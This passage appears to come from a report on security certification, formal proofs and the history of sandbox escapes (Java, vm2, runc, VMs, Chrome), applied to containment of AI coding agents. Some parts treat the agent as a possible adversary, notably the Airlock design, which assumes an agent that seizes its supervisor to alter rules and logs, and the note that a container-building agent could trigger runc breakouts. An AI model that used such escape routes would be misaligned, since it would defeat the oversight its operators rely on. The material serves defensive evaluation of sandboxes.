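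Some people also applied the rating to versions of NT that the NSA had not rated. Ed Curry, a former Microsoft contractor, told the Pentagon in 1998 that Microsoft had misled the government into buying these unrated versions. Microsoft denied it, and Curry was not a neutral witness, having fallen out with the company over a contract. His evidence included a 1997 Microsoft guide to NT 4.0 that he said repeatedly described NT as C2-evaluated (Route Fifty, *Former Microsoft contractor Ed Curry says that the company deliberately misled government buyers*, 1998). NT 4.0 was still under evaluation when he complained. The Navy had nevertheless made it a standard operating system, though Navy rules treated a C2 rating as desirable but not required.

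NT 4.0 received its C2 rating on 2 December 1999, this time with networking included. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2* gives the scope as Service Pack 6a with one further patch, four models of Compaq server, and six configurations. Microsoft told customers who would use none of those configurations that the rating still confirmed NT's "strong, flexible security architecture". It also said C2 was generally acknowledged to be the highest rating a general-purpose operating system could achieve. That is hard to reconcile with the NSA evaluators' guide, which mentions versions of UNIX rated as high as B3.

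Microsoft's technical staff were more careful than its marketing. The support article *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* states that "no operating system is ever C2 certified", because certification applies to a particular installation, including its hardware and surroundings. It also explains that Microsoft left some NT components out of the evaluation to save time.

### Windows 2000 and its non-hostile users

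In October 2002 Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4. Microsoft (2002) announced that the certificate covered the broadest set of "real-world scenarios" of any operating system so far. The announcement named the level and the laboratory but did not mention the protection profile, which describes the adversary assumed in the evaluation.

The profile was the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), the successor to class C2. It was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The NSA explicitly excluded "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers". The profile also assumed that administrators were competent and neither careless nor hostile, that strangers could not get to the machines, and that every other computer on the network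 was under the same management. It derived its requirements from a general policy on who should have access to what, and listed no specific threats.

The profile required only EAL3. Microsoft chose EAL4 and added a requirement on how it would handle reported flaws, so evaluators examined Windows 2000 more deeply than the profile required, but under the same assumptions about its environment. EAL4 includes an analysis of whether the product resists attackers with "low attack potential", but evaluators make that analysis within the security target's assumptions.

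Shapiro paraphrased the profile as "Don't hook this to the Internet, don't run e-mail". He added that users should install software only if they completely trusted its developer, which probably ruled out a word processor. He acknowledged that no standard profile for operating systems was more complete, and that commercial systems such as Linux were no better than Microsoft's. He thought the certificate gave reasonably strong confidence that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

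Shapiro compared an EAL4 evaluation to an accounting audit that checks whether the paperwork is there but never whether the numbers are correct, and wrote that the evaluators inspected "essentially none of the code". In a mailing-list message titled *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) blamed a form of "grade inflation". He said people in the Common Criteria community worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult, so they modestly exaggerated what the levels achieved. Shapiro had a stake in the argument, since he was building a research operating system that he expected to reach EAL7.

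Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, defends the examination and is more accurate than Shapiro on the facts. The official method for EAL4 requires evaluators to examine a sample of the code. They choose it partly for its complexity and for weaknesses they suspect from the design, and they keep sampling until they are confident. They also judge whether the design is sound, repeat some of the developer's tests and visit the development site.

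The record of the Windows 2000 evaluation supports Jarvis. According to the National Information Assurance Partnership's *Validation Report* (2002), the laboratory installed five configurations and ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on each. It also ran the manual tests and wrote extra tests for areas that Microsoft's had missed or covered poorly. An auditor who did the equivalent would have checked quite a few of the numbers. Still, most of the tests described in the report check that security functions work as specified, which is easier to show than that a skilled attacker cannot bypass them.

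The two men hardly disagree about the profile. Jarvis accepts that its requirements are not enough for a computer connected to the internet, but replies that nobody said they were. He wants customers to read the security target and stop comparing products by level alone. This is a fair defence of the scheme, but he expects a lot of customers. Microsoft's announcement described the laboratory's "rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level", although EAL4 required only a sample of the code, and it omitted the assumption that users are not hostile. Even the validation report described the adversary slightly differently from the profile. It refers to "a relatively benign environment" but adds that users are not expected to be trustworthy and may try to bypass the controls.

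Vendors continued to advertise their assurance levels. When later versions of Windows received EAL4 in 2005, Urs, in a post on Microsoft's site titled *Windows Platform Common Criteria Certification (EAL4)*, welcomed the "credibility on the market" and called the level the highest achievable for such systems, though at least one general-purpose operating system, XTS-400, has reached EAL5. A reader's comment under TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes another company's boast that its "EAL4+" was "far stronger than other vendors' EAL4 ratings". The plus sign only means that the evaluation included some requirement beyond the standard package. For Windows 2000, that requirement was the procedure for handling flaws, which is useful but does not make any boundary harder to cross. There is little or no published evidence on whether products at higher levels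 fail less often.

### Britain's tests of vendors' own claims

In the 2000s the British government ran a simpler scheme, the Claims Tested Mark. A vendor stated what its product or service did for security, and an accredited laboratory tested whether that was true. The scheme had no assurance levels. It was for the same market as EAL1 and EAL2, and its designers wanted it to be quicker and cheaper than the Common Criteria. CESG, the government's technical authority for information security, took charge of it in April 2008. As with the Common Criteria, a successful test did not guarantee that the product had no exploitable flaws.

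Of these schemes, this one is probably the closest precedent for checking containment claims, because it tests a statement that customers can read. Its weakness is that the vendor chooses the statement. The maker of an agent runtime could claim that sandboxed code cannot change files outside the project folder, and pass the test honestly, without mentioning whether that code can send data out over the network.

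In September 2010 CESG, which was in charge of the mark, announced that a new scheme, Commercial Product Assurance, would "overtake" the part that covered products. The replacement doesn't show whether testing vendors' claims had worked, and it is unclear whether the mark survived for services.

### The American move to protection profiles

The United States, by contrast, reduced the vendor's choice. Its scheme now evaluates a product only if the vendor claims strict conformance with an approved protection profile. In September 2012, most of the countries that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates agreed to move away from assurance levels and towards shared protection profiles that have no stated level. Under a new agreement in July 2014, members recognise evaluations against a shared profile written by international groups of technical experts, or evaluations at EAL1 and EAL2.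 Some European countries still accept one another's certificates at higher levels.

By 2007, American critics were complaining that an evaluation often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars without necessarily making the product more secure, that evaluators spent most of their effort on documents, and that a product was generally obsolete by the time the paperwork was ready. A shared profile should cut some of this work, because experts settle the requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, only once. It also makes certificates easier to compare, because two firewalls that conform to the same profile have at least met the same requirements.

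The change does less to fix the problem Shapiro raised. Windows 2000 did conform to a government profile, and that profile assumed a weak adversary. A profile for agent runtimes that assumed a well-behaved agent would have the same defect, however strictly laboratories applied it.

### Slow, costly and tied to one version

The usual objection to certification is that the product has changed by the time the certificate arrives, and the history of Windows largely supports this. The NSA's evaluators expected a C2 or B1 evaluation to take about a year after the developer had prepared its documents and tests. The Common Criteria became a standard in 1999, but Microsoft's *Overview* of the Windows 2000 certificate explains that testing took so long that results for operating systems submitted then were only becoming available in 2002. The NSA did not charge for its evaluations, yet in the mid to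 late 1990s vendors reported spending between $1 million and $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4, which a small company that makes a sandbox for coding agents could hardly afford.

The Windows 2000 certificate covered Service Pack 3 with one additional fix, but not Service Pack 4, which Microsoft released the following June. The certificate's last day was 7 September 2012, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*, part of a public database. For most of that decade, users could stay on the certified version only by leaving known flaws unpatched, because the laboratory had not examined Microsoft's later security updates. Agent runtimes change much faster. Anthropic, for example, revised its sandbox documentation within five months, less than half the time the NSA allowed for a C2 evaluation.

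As a partial remedy, the NSA let a vendor train its own analyst to study each change to a rated product and present the results to an NSA review board, which could extend the rating to the new version. This was far quicker than a new evaluation, but the vendor did most of the examination itself.

A certificate can also stay in force after its claims stop being true, even if the product has not changed. In 2017 researchers found that a family of certified smart-card products generated weak encryption keys. The security target claimed a standard method of generating them, but the developer had used its own unpublished method, and a German laboratory had approved it. Neither the German nor the French certification body revoked the certificates. The German body held that it could withdraw a certificate only if it had issued it under a misconception, for example on wrong evidence, and that people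 should presume a certificate loses validity as new attacks appear. On that view, a certificate describes an examination made at a particular time, and a buyer misreads it by treating it as a description of the product today.

Certification gave outsiders a fixed scope, an outside examiner and a public record, which the current documentation for agent runtimes mostly lacks. The Windows NT rating had a narrow scope, but it was specific enough for readers to see how a rated system and a vulnerable one could both be called Windows NT. The examiner also found gaps in Microsoft's tests and filled them.

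The laboratory that examined Windows 2000 was not fully independent, since Microsoft was paying it. The *Validation Report* describes two disputes over whether Windows 2000 conformed to its profile. The profile listed two methods of selecting events for the audit log, and Windows provided only one. The National Information Assurance Partnership, the government body, decided that one was enough. The profile also required tests of the underlying machine, which Microsoft's security target omitted. The laboratory sided with Microsoft, arguing that the requirement did not apply because the hardware was part of the product under evaluation, and the Partnership accepted this after "considerable discussion". Both rulings may well have been right, and outsiders can judge them because the Partnership published them, with the reasoning, in an appendix to the report.

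## What proofs and design arguments establish

Even the Orange Book's top class required proofs only about a product's design, not its code. Since 2009, a few developers have also proved statements about the code that runs. Most sandbox makers rely on the weaker argument that a design with little code and few openings gives an attacker less to work with. Product descriptions can make proofs and design arguments look alike, since both are reasons to expect a boundary to hold and neither involves anyone attacking it.

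### What a machine-checked proof contains

A proof about software has three parts. The model is a mathematical description of the system, including how the processor carries out instructions. The property is an exact statement about the model, for example that no program can change memory it has no permission to change. The assumptions are the claims people accept without proof, above all that the real machine behaves like the model. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step.

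A mistake in the proof itself is a small worry, because the checker is a short program that others have verified. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it is "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past" a checker, and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review that code. But passing the checker does not show that the proven property is the one users need. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their point is sound, though their employer sells this kind of work.

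On kirancodes.me, for example, a programmer quotes one of the main theorems about lean-zip, a compression program. It states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This is a useful guarantee against losing files, but it covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can send a file that no legitimate compressor produced.

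### What seL4's developers proved

The best-known proof of isolation is for seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that does only the few jobs that need full control of the machine and leaves the rest, such as most device drivers, to ordinary programs. In 2009 its developers, then at the Australian research organisation NICTA, proved that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. This property, called functional correctness, also rules out buffer overflows and several other common programming errors.

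Functional correctness alone does not give isolation, since a kernel could faithfully follow a specification that lets programs read each other's memory. The developers therefore also proved that seL4's specification has three security properties:

- Integrity: no program can write to anything without authority.
- Confidentiality: no program can read anything without authority.
- Non-interference: components stay isolated from each other if the system's configuration separates them adequately.

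The C code inherits these properties because it does only what the specification allows. NICTA (2013) presented the information-flow theorem as the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel. The developers also extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so users of those processors need not trust the compiler.

According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The kernels under most agent sandboxes are far larger than seL4 and have no comparable proof.

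In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the developers list what they took for granted.

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | It handles entry to and exit from the kernel, and direct access to hardware |
| The start-up code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The proof begins only once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent state |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | A faulty chip can break any property |
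| The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly | The model leaves caches out |
| The developers found every condition that keeps the kernel's own memory access predictable | The checker cannot detect a missing condition |
| No device writes to memory directly, or such devices behave | A misbehaving device could overwrite the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak (confidentiality only) | Programs can leak secrets through timing |

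The developers argue that such a list is an advantage because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. Their argument is reasonable, and makers of agent runtimes rarely publish anything as specific. The developers also acknowledge that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

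The guarantee also depends on the platform and settings. seL4's developers warn that not every property is available on every platform, and an older version of their documentation lists a single Arm platform with the full set of proofs. In 2013 the information-flow theorem applied only if devices did not access memory directly or deliver interrupts, and most servers depend on both.

### Spectre and Meltdown

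Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in January 2018, show what happens when a hardware assumption fails. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the early work has already changed which data sits in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can detect the change by timing its own reads. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory this way on most Intel processors then in use. Spectre, which affected processors from several manufacturers, let an attacker induce other software to expose its own secrets.

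In both cases the software could do exactly what its specification required and still leak. A proof of confidentiality would have remained mathematically correct, but it would no longer have described the actual machine. The integrity property survived because both attacks only read data and the property does not depend on the assumption about leaks. A developer could therefore still claim that no program could change another's memory, but had to withdraw any claim that secrets could not leak or add the missing condition.

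seL4's developers had excluded timing channels from their theorem by 2013, nearly five years before anyone announced the flaws, so their full statement stayed true. Their shorter statements are less careful. On the project's website, seL4's developers include "absence of information leakage" among the properties they have proved. The one-line summary of assumptions beside it names assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, hardware and direct memory access by devices, but not timing. Somebody who reads only that page will come away with a stronger claim than the developers make in their full list.

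The maker of an agent runtime could easily commit a worse error by advertising "a formally verified kernel". That phrase omits the platform, configuration and timing. It could also lead customers to wrongly assume the proof covers other software, such as the egress-filtering proxy, and folders the user has shared with the agent.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, showed that proofs had come to take far less effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by the two companies and published by Anthropic, describes how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

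The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for bugs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test already includes a small program that passes an input to the library and should not crash. Anthropic and Theorem stated that expectation as a mathematical property, Claude wrote a proof, and a checker called Rocq verified it. The proof covers all inputs up to a limit, whereas a test can try only some of them.

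Anthropic's introduction calls for "ways to prove that code is free of bugs", but the result is much narrower, which makes it a good model for a containment claim. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits. For one library compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, the claim is that the compiled test program, given any input under 64 MB, exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The program is single-threaded and self-contained, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux.

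Each limit excludes something users might care about. The 239 test programs cover about two entry points per library, so an application that calls any other function gets no guarantee. The proofs apply to RISC-V machine code, but most laptops and servers use x86 or Arm chips, for which a compiler produces different code from the same source. A program can also exit normally after giving a wrong answer or revealing a secret. The 123 libraries are only the successes, and Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove.

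Claude had to repair some of the libraries first. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The proof for a repaired library applies only to the repaired code, so people still running the old version don't benefit from it.

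The restriction to RISC-V may not last. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof for a complete x86 program running as a Linux process, the first that Leip knows of. x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. None of these results proves isolation, but the programs that enforce a sandbox's boundaries also have to read input that an attacker may have written, so similar proofs for a proxy or a virtual disk would be directly useful to someone who runs agents.

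### Fewer places for a flaw

Developers without a proof can still argue from design. Any code an attacker can reach may contain a mistake, so a sandbox that exposes less code and accepts fewer kinds of request should have fewer exploitable mistakes. Sharing less code with the host helps for the same reason.

Firecracker is the standard example. By Agache and colleagues' line counts, QEMU's monitor is about 28 times the size of Firecracker's, but both also rely on KVM. With KVM included, the ratio is roughly nine to one, which is still large. Line counts are a crude comparison, because an attacker inside the virtual machine can reach only part of either program. Measuring the reachable part would provide better evidence.

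The argument supports ranking similar designs, but not estimating how long each would withstand a skilled attacker, who needs only one usable flaw. A proof about Firecracker's 50,000 lines of code would establish more. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, it would be over a million lines long. That would once have been a daunting amount of work, but it is much less than Claude wrote in a few weeks, though proofs in different systems are hard to compare by length.

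SideKernel is still a prototype, and Prasakis calls its security case "architectural". The agent runs on a stripped-down Linux kernel in its own microVM. To reach the Mac, it would have to break out of the virtual machine monitor, which Prasakis wrote on top of Apple's virtualization software. Prasakis adds that cloud providers use microVMs such as Firecracker to run untrusted code. That supports the general design, but SideKernel, like Docker Sandboxes, has its own monitor, so Firecracker's record does not apply to it. Prasakis also acknowledges that nobody has formally reviewed the implementation's security.

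Prasakis evaluated SideKernel's usability with 23 tests of file sharing, networking and set-up. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19. Two tests checked whether a user could restrict outbound traffic, but none involved an attempt to escape. Prasakis also lists risks that SideKernel's design allows for the sake of convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the current folder, and any network port it opens appears automatically on the Mac, which could expose a malicious service. Prasakis lists no risk from the clipboard that SideKernel shares with the Mac, although Docker warns its own users about clipboard sharing.

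Prasakis reasonably declines to rank microVMs against Seatbelt without a threat model. The design argument favours microVMs because they expose less code, whereas commands under Seatbelt still use the Mac's own kernel. But Seatbelt protects the Mac through rules about which requests that kernel will grant, and counting exposed code doesn't measure how good those rules are. Whether the amount of exposed code or the quality of the rules matters more depends on the adversary.

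### Airlock's two protected machines

Most agent sandboxes have a supervisor, a program that decides which files and websites the agent may use. An agent that takes over the supervisor's machine can change the rules and the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory is protected by the processor and its firmware, even from the host.

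The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own. When the agent requests a web page, the request goes to the supervisor's machine, where the supervisor checks the destination against the user's policy and opens the connection if the policy allows it. The agent holds only fake credentials, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in approved requests. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until an outside ledger has stored a record of it, so an agent that later took over the supervisor could not erase that record.

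Abdollahi and colleagues assume an unusually strong attacker, who controls everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and whom the host may be helping. Users must trust the hardware, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, which includes another Linux kernel. The trusted code is therefore not small, but the agent's machine has only two devices for reaching the outside, one for files and one for network connections. The researchers exclude physical attacks and the misuse of services that the policy permits, and they do not promise to close every timing channel. A flaw like Meltdown in the protected hardware could therefore still defeat the design.

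The evaluation measured whether Airlock works and how fast it is. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the researchers tested its functions on an emulator and measured its speed on a small development board. Across twelve tasks, each run six times, an agent took an average of 91.4 seconds in Airlock, compared with 85.7 seconds in a single virtual machine. With the outside ledger switched on, the Airlock average rose to 95.0 seconds. Bulk transfers between the two machines were 51 to 70% slower than between two programs in one machine.

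Abdollahi and colleagues argue from Airlock's design that it contains powerful agents "more robustly than existing software sandboxes", but they report no attempt to break it. The argument is plausible, and they state its assumptions clearly. However, the development board lacks the hardware checks that are supposed to keep the machines apart and imitates them in software, so even a determined attack on it would have revealed little about how strong the real boundary is.

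## How earlier sandboxes were broken and how their claims changed

People have attacked some older sandboxes for years, so we can compare their developers' claims with what happened. In two of the cases below, the sandbox shared a process with the code it was meant to confine. The others are containers, virtual machines and the Chrome browser, whose developers have probably handled the problem best.

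### Java applets and the Security Manager

From 1996, web pages could run small Java programs, called applets, on a visitor's computer. Java's Security Manager kept applets away from the visitor's files and most of the network. Mullan (2021) wrote in *JEP 411*, the proposal to retire the Security Manager, that it protected "the integrity of users' machines and the confidentiality of their data".

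The applet ran in the same process as Java's own libraries, which had all the permissions the applet lacked. Any library method that touched a file or a network connection therefore had to check with the Security Manager first. Mullan thinks this scheme was feasible because Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code. Later versions added database connections, remote calls and reflection, which lets a program find and call other code by name. Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486* that, by the end, more than 1,000 methods had to check for permission. More than 1,200 others had to raise their own privileges briefly to do legitimate work for less trusted code. A mistake in any of these methods could let an applet use the library's permissions.

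Attackers found such mistakes repeatedly. In August 2012 they used an unpatched flaw in which trusted library code gave applets access to parts of Java reserved for Java itself. After another such flaw in January 2013, the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers. Slow patching helped the Flashback malware infect some 600,000 Macs in early 2012, many through a flaw that Oracle had fixed in February but Apple did not fix on Macs until April. The US Federal Trade Commission later brought a case over old Java versions that stayed on users' computers after updates.

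Java's developers first tried to extend the claim by redesigning the Security Manager in Java 1.2 to restrict all code, including programs the user had installed, and to limit the damage from accidental flaws as well as malice. It was off by default, and Mullan and Buckley write that most of the few applications that turned it on "blindly grant all permissions to their code". Oracle removed the browser plugin for applets in 2018, and Java 24 permanently disabled the Security Manager in 2025. Mullan and Buckley now tell developers to sandbox Java programs from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system restrictions.

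In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone objected to the Security Manager's removal, arguing that code should have only the permissions it needs. He has a point, because a container restricts a whole program and cannot give one plugin fewer rights than the code beside it. Java's developers explicitly declined to provide another way to restrict individual parts of a program. They did handle the withdrawal well in one respect. Java 24 reports an error and exits if someone tries to start it with the Security Manager on, so nobody can go on believing that the Security Manager protects them.

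### Node.js and vm2

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers. Its built-in vm module can run a piece of code with its own set of global variables. The Node.js documentation page *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns that the module "is not a security mechanism" and should not run untrusted code. Older documentation had the same warning but called the separate environment a "sandbox", and had to explain that the word "does not confer any security guarantees". The current introduction calls it a "context", a small change that removes a word many readers would take as a promise of security.

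The vm2 library, which Patrik Simek started around 2014, came with a promise of security that the built-in module lacked. It placed a proxy, or go-between, around every object that passed between the untrusted script and the host program. The old project page, preserved with Simek's later farewell letter, advertised that vm2 could run untrusted code "Securely!" and was "immune to all known methods of attacks". Read strictly, the second claim covered only attacks that somebody had already reported, but few readers would have taken it so narrowly.

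The basic idea behind vm2 was weak because one object in JavaScript usually leads to many others, and a script that gets hold of a single unguarded object from the host program can often take over the whole process. Researchers reported several such escapes in the first half of 2023. According to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning*, Simek announced the end of the project on 11 July. He wrote of "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible" and recommended another library. A notice that vm2 "should not be used for production" appeared on npm's *vm2* page, where programmers download the library, directly above the old text with "Securely!".

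The project later resumed. In January 2026 its maintainers released version 3.10.2 to fix a new escape, as heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* reports. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* has 45 entries for 2026, up to version 3.12.1, though some concern crashes or leaked information rather than escapes. About a dozen describe a way around an earlier fix. Roughly half depend on settings, typically a host module that the developer had allowed the script to use. Others work against the default configuration, including two that appear only on Node.js 26 because changes in Node.js had undermined vm2's defences.

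The vm2 library was hard to repair piece by piece. One of its settings lets a script create further sandboxes inside its own. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, carried a warning in May that a script could use this setting to run commands on the host even if the developer had blocked its access to all modules. The maintainers made vm2 reject that combination of settings, but two later advisories on GitLab's list report other ways of writing the same configuration that the check had missed. The maintainers now call the setting an escape hatch by design and tell users not to turn it on for untrusted code.

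vm2's maintainers also rewrote their security claim, but not consistently. The README for version 3.11.5 opens with a disclaimer that people will probably find new escapes, that vm2 should not be the only defence, and that anyone running code from strangers should use stronger isolation. But the feature list below it still says vm2 runs untrusted code "securely", and a later passage states flatly that "vm2 prevents sandbox escapes". The disclaimer is better supported, but a reader in a hurry could easily miss it. The library has been widely used; Snyk, a security company, has put its downloads at nearly 1.5 million a week.

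### runc in 2019, 2024 and 2025

The maintainers of runc, the program that usually sets up containers, treat an escape as a vulnerability, so they at least imply that containers should prevent escapes. All three escapes below exploited mistakes in container setup.

In February 2019 Aleksa Sarai, a runc maintainer, announced a breakout that affected every version of runc (*CVE-2019-5736*, 2019). Code in a container could take over the runc program on the host and so gain full control of the machine, according to Ubuntu's *runC / docker.io privileged container escape (CVE-2019-5736)* (2019). The attack worked only in "privileged" containers, which here means containers whose administrator account is also the administrator of the host. Docker normally runs containers this way.

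The January 2024 flaw, in which runc left a file handle open, affected version 1.1.11 and all earlier versions (OSV, *CVE-2024-21626*, 2024). The maintainers released the fix along with further changes to prevent similar mistakes (Sarai, *runc*, 2024).

Three more runc breakouts followed twenty-two months later. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, reports that two of them affected all known versions. In each case, an attacker could trick runc into giving access to sensitive kernel settings while it was preparing a container. The attacker needed some control over how the container started, for instance through a malicious image or the instructions for building one. A coding agent with permission to build containers has this control because it writes those instructions.

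One of the three was a variant of a flaw from 2019. Sarai calls the original fix "fairly limited" and says that the maintainers knew this kind of attack was possible, had discussed it at conferences as future work, and were preparing a more thorough repair when others reported the problem. The same flaw also weakened a second layer of defence. Linux can attach security labels to a container's processes and use them to refuse forbidden actions, but runc applies the labels, and the flaw let an attacker stop it from doing so. Two layers give less protection than they seem to if the same program has to set up both. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), from the foundation behind Kubernetes, still suggests that these labels can help against some of the attacks, but according to Sarai's analysis they do not stop the full version of this one.

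runc's maintainers responded with more than 20 patches and checked every place where runc writes to a file. Sarai found similar flaws in two other runtimes, youki and crun, and described them as very easy mistakes to make. A fourth runtime, LXC, appeared to have related bugs, but its developers did not count them as security issues. They consider any container unsafe if its administrator is also the host's administrator, a position Ubuntu noted in 2019. LXC's claim is narrower than the one runc's maintainers implied, and none of these escapes disproved it.

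### Virtual machines from VENOM to 2026

The claim for virtual machines is stronger, because each guest has its own kernel. In May 2015 the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a memory error that had been in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller since 2004. Someone with administrator rights in a guest could use it to crash the monitor and possibly run code on the host. On some systems the faulty code stayed active even after an administrator had disabled the floppy drive.

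QEMU's developers have since narrowed their claim. Their security policy separates uses where the guest may be hostile, which rely on hardware acceleration and a limited set of devices, from all other uses. They don't treat flaws that affect only the other uses as security bugs, and they tell those users not to rely on QEMU for isolation. Firecracker's short list of devices reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In 2019 its developers fixed a memory error in an optional device that carries messages between guest and host.

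In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three flaws that attackers were already using. Together, the flaws could let an attacker with administrator access to a guest take control of the host. One was in a communication channel between guest and host, another was in a file-sharing feature, and the third let the attacker escape an additional sandbox that VMware had put around its own monitor. In January 2026 the security firm Huntress described an attack from the previous month with a toolkit that probably used the same flaws. File names in the toolkit suggested that someone had been building it in February 2024, a year before the flaws became public. If so, even customers who had installed every available update were exposed for that year. The December victims had apparently not installed the patch, which had been available for nine months.

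### Chrome's sandbox

Chrome processes each web page in a renderer, a process with very few rights, and a separate browser process handles files and other sensitive resources on its behalf. In their design documents, Chrome's developers treat the renderer as malicious from almost the moment it starts. They also state that the sandbox cannot protect against flaws in the operating system's kernel. The code that reads web pages is large and often faulty, but a flaw in it does not by itself make their claim about the sandbox false, because an attacker needs a second flaw to get out.

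Attackers have found such flaws many times. In March 2025, for example, the security company Kaspersky caught a group escaping Chrome's sandbox on Windows to spy on Russian organisations. The mistake was in the code that passes messages and access rights between Chrome's processes, and Google fixed it within days. Chrome normally updates itself, so users spend less time on a version with known flaws, although they still have to restart the browser.

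Chrome's developers have kept adding layers. In 2018, after Spectre, they gave each website its own process on desktop computers, so that the memory a malicious page could read would hold less worth stealing. In 2024 they announced another sandbox within the renderer, around the JavaScript engine. They compared the first release to a beta and said it still had problems to fix before it would be a strong boundary, but they began paying researchers for ways around it. That year Google also raised its highest Chrome reward to $250,000 for an attack that runs code outside the sandbox, and in 2025 it paid that sum for a single escape.

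Chrome's boundary can still be broken, and few makers of agent runtimes have Google's budget. But it takes little effort to document what a sandbox does not cover, or to say that a new layer is unfinished.

### Where the failures came from

The table sorts the causes, but the line between a core mechanism and a feature is partly a matter of judgement, particularly for runc, which only sets up the mechanism.

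| Sandbox | Core mechanism | Features around it | Configuration | Late or partial repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java's Security Manager | Safety depended on correct checks throughout the libraries | New libraries brought many more places to check | Off by default; most users granted every permission | Apple's delay in 2012; old versions left on computers |
| vm2 | One unguarded object could open the whole process | New Node.js features got around the proxies | Risky modules and nested sandboxes | Many incomplete fixes; none at all for a time after July 2023 |
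| runc | The kernel's separation worked as designed | Mistakes while setting up the container | Administrator rights shared with the host; untrusted images | A limited fix from 2019, broken in 2025 |
| Virtual machines | Not the cause in these cases | Emulated devices, message channels and file sharing | Disabling a device did not always remove its code | VMware hosts attacked nine months after the repair |
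| Chrome | Limits on the renderer mostly held | Messages between processes | Less of a factor, since most users keep the defaults | Shorter, because of automatic updates |

The core mechanism was the main problem only in Java and vm2, where trusted and untrusted code shared a process. Defenders had to make every interaction between the two safe. There were a great many, and each new feature of the language or its libraries added more. Both projects eventually told users to run hostile code behind an outside boundary. Some agent runtimes still rely on a language runtime for isolation, and a developer who makes a strong claim for such a runtime should explain why it would fare better than Java and vm2 did.

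In the other cases, attackers mostly went through code added to make the sandbox usable. This is a problem for runtime developers' design arguments, because a claim that names only the hypervisor leaves out the devices and shared folders, where the flaws in these cases were. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel both have new monitors with file sharing, and their developers would make a stronger case if they reported tests of that code in particular.

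Configuration and late patching seldom created the flaws, but they determined who was exposed to them. According to Sarai, for example, containers whose administrator was not also the host's administrator would have escaped much of the damage in 2025. A containment claim that omits the configuration and version therefore leaves out much of what determined whether users were safe.

### Why counts of flaws do not rank sandboxes

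Counts of published escapes are a poor basis for ranking products, as vm2 shows. GitLab's list has four entries for 2023, none for 2024 or 2025, and 45 for 2026. The library was already vulnerable during the two years without entries, when the project was dormant and its users had been told to stop using it. One flaw published in 2026 affected every version from 3.9.6 until the repair in 3.11.0, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-44005* (2026) records. Some of the later flaws were new, since they depended on recent versions of Node.js, but much of the rise must reflect more people looking for flaws and a maintainer who was publishing again.

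Projects also differ in what they count as a flaw. The same kind of mistake led to published vulnerabilities in runc but none in LXC, because LXC's developers had never promised that such containers were safe. Severity scores also depend on which system is being assessed. Sarai scored the 2025 flaws at 7.3 out of 10 for runc itself, and warned that they would probably score much higher for a network-accessible system such as Docker or Kubernetes.

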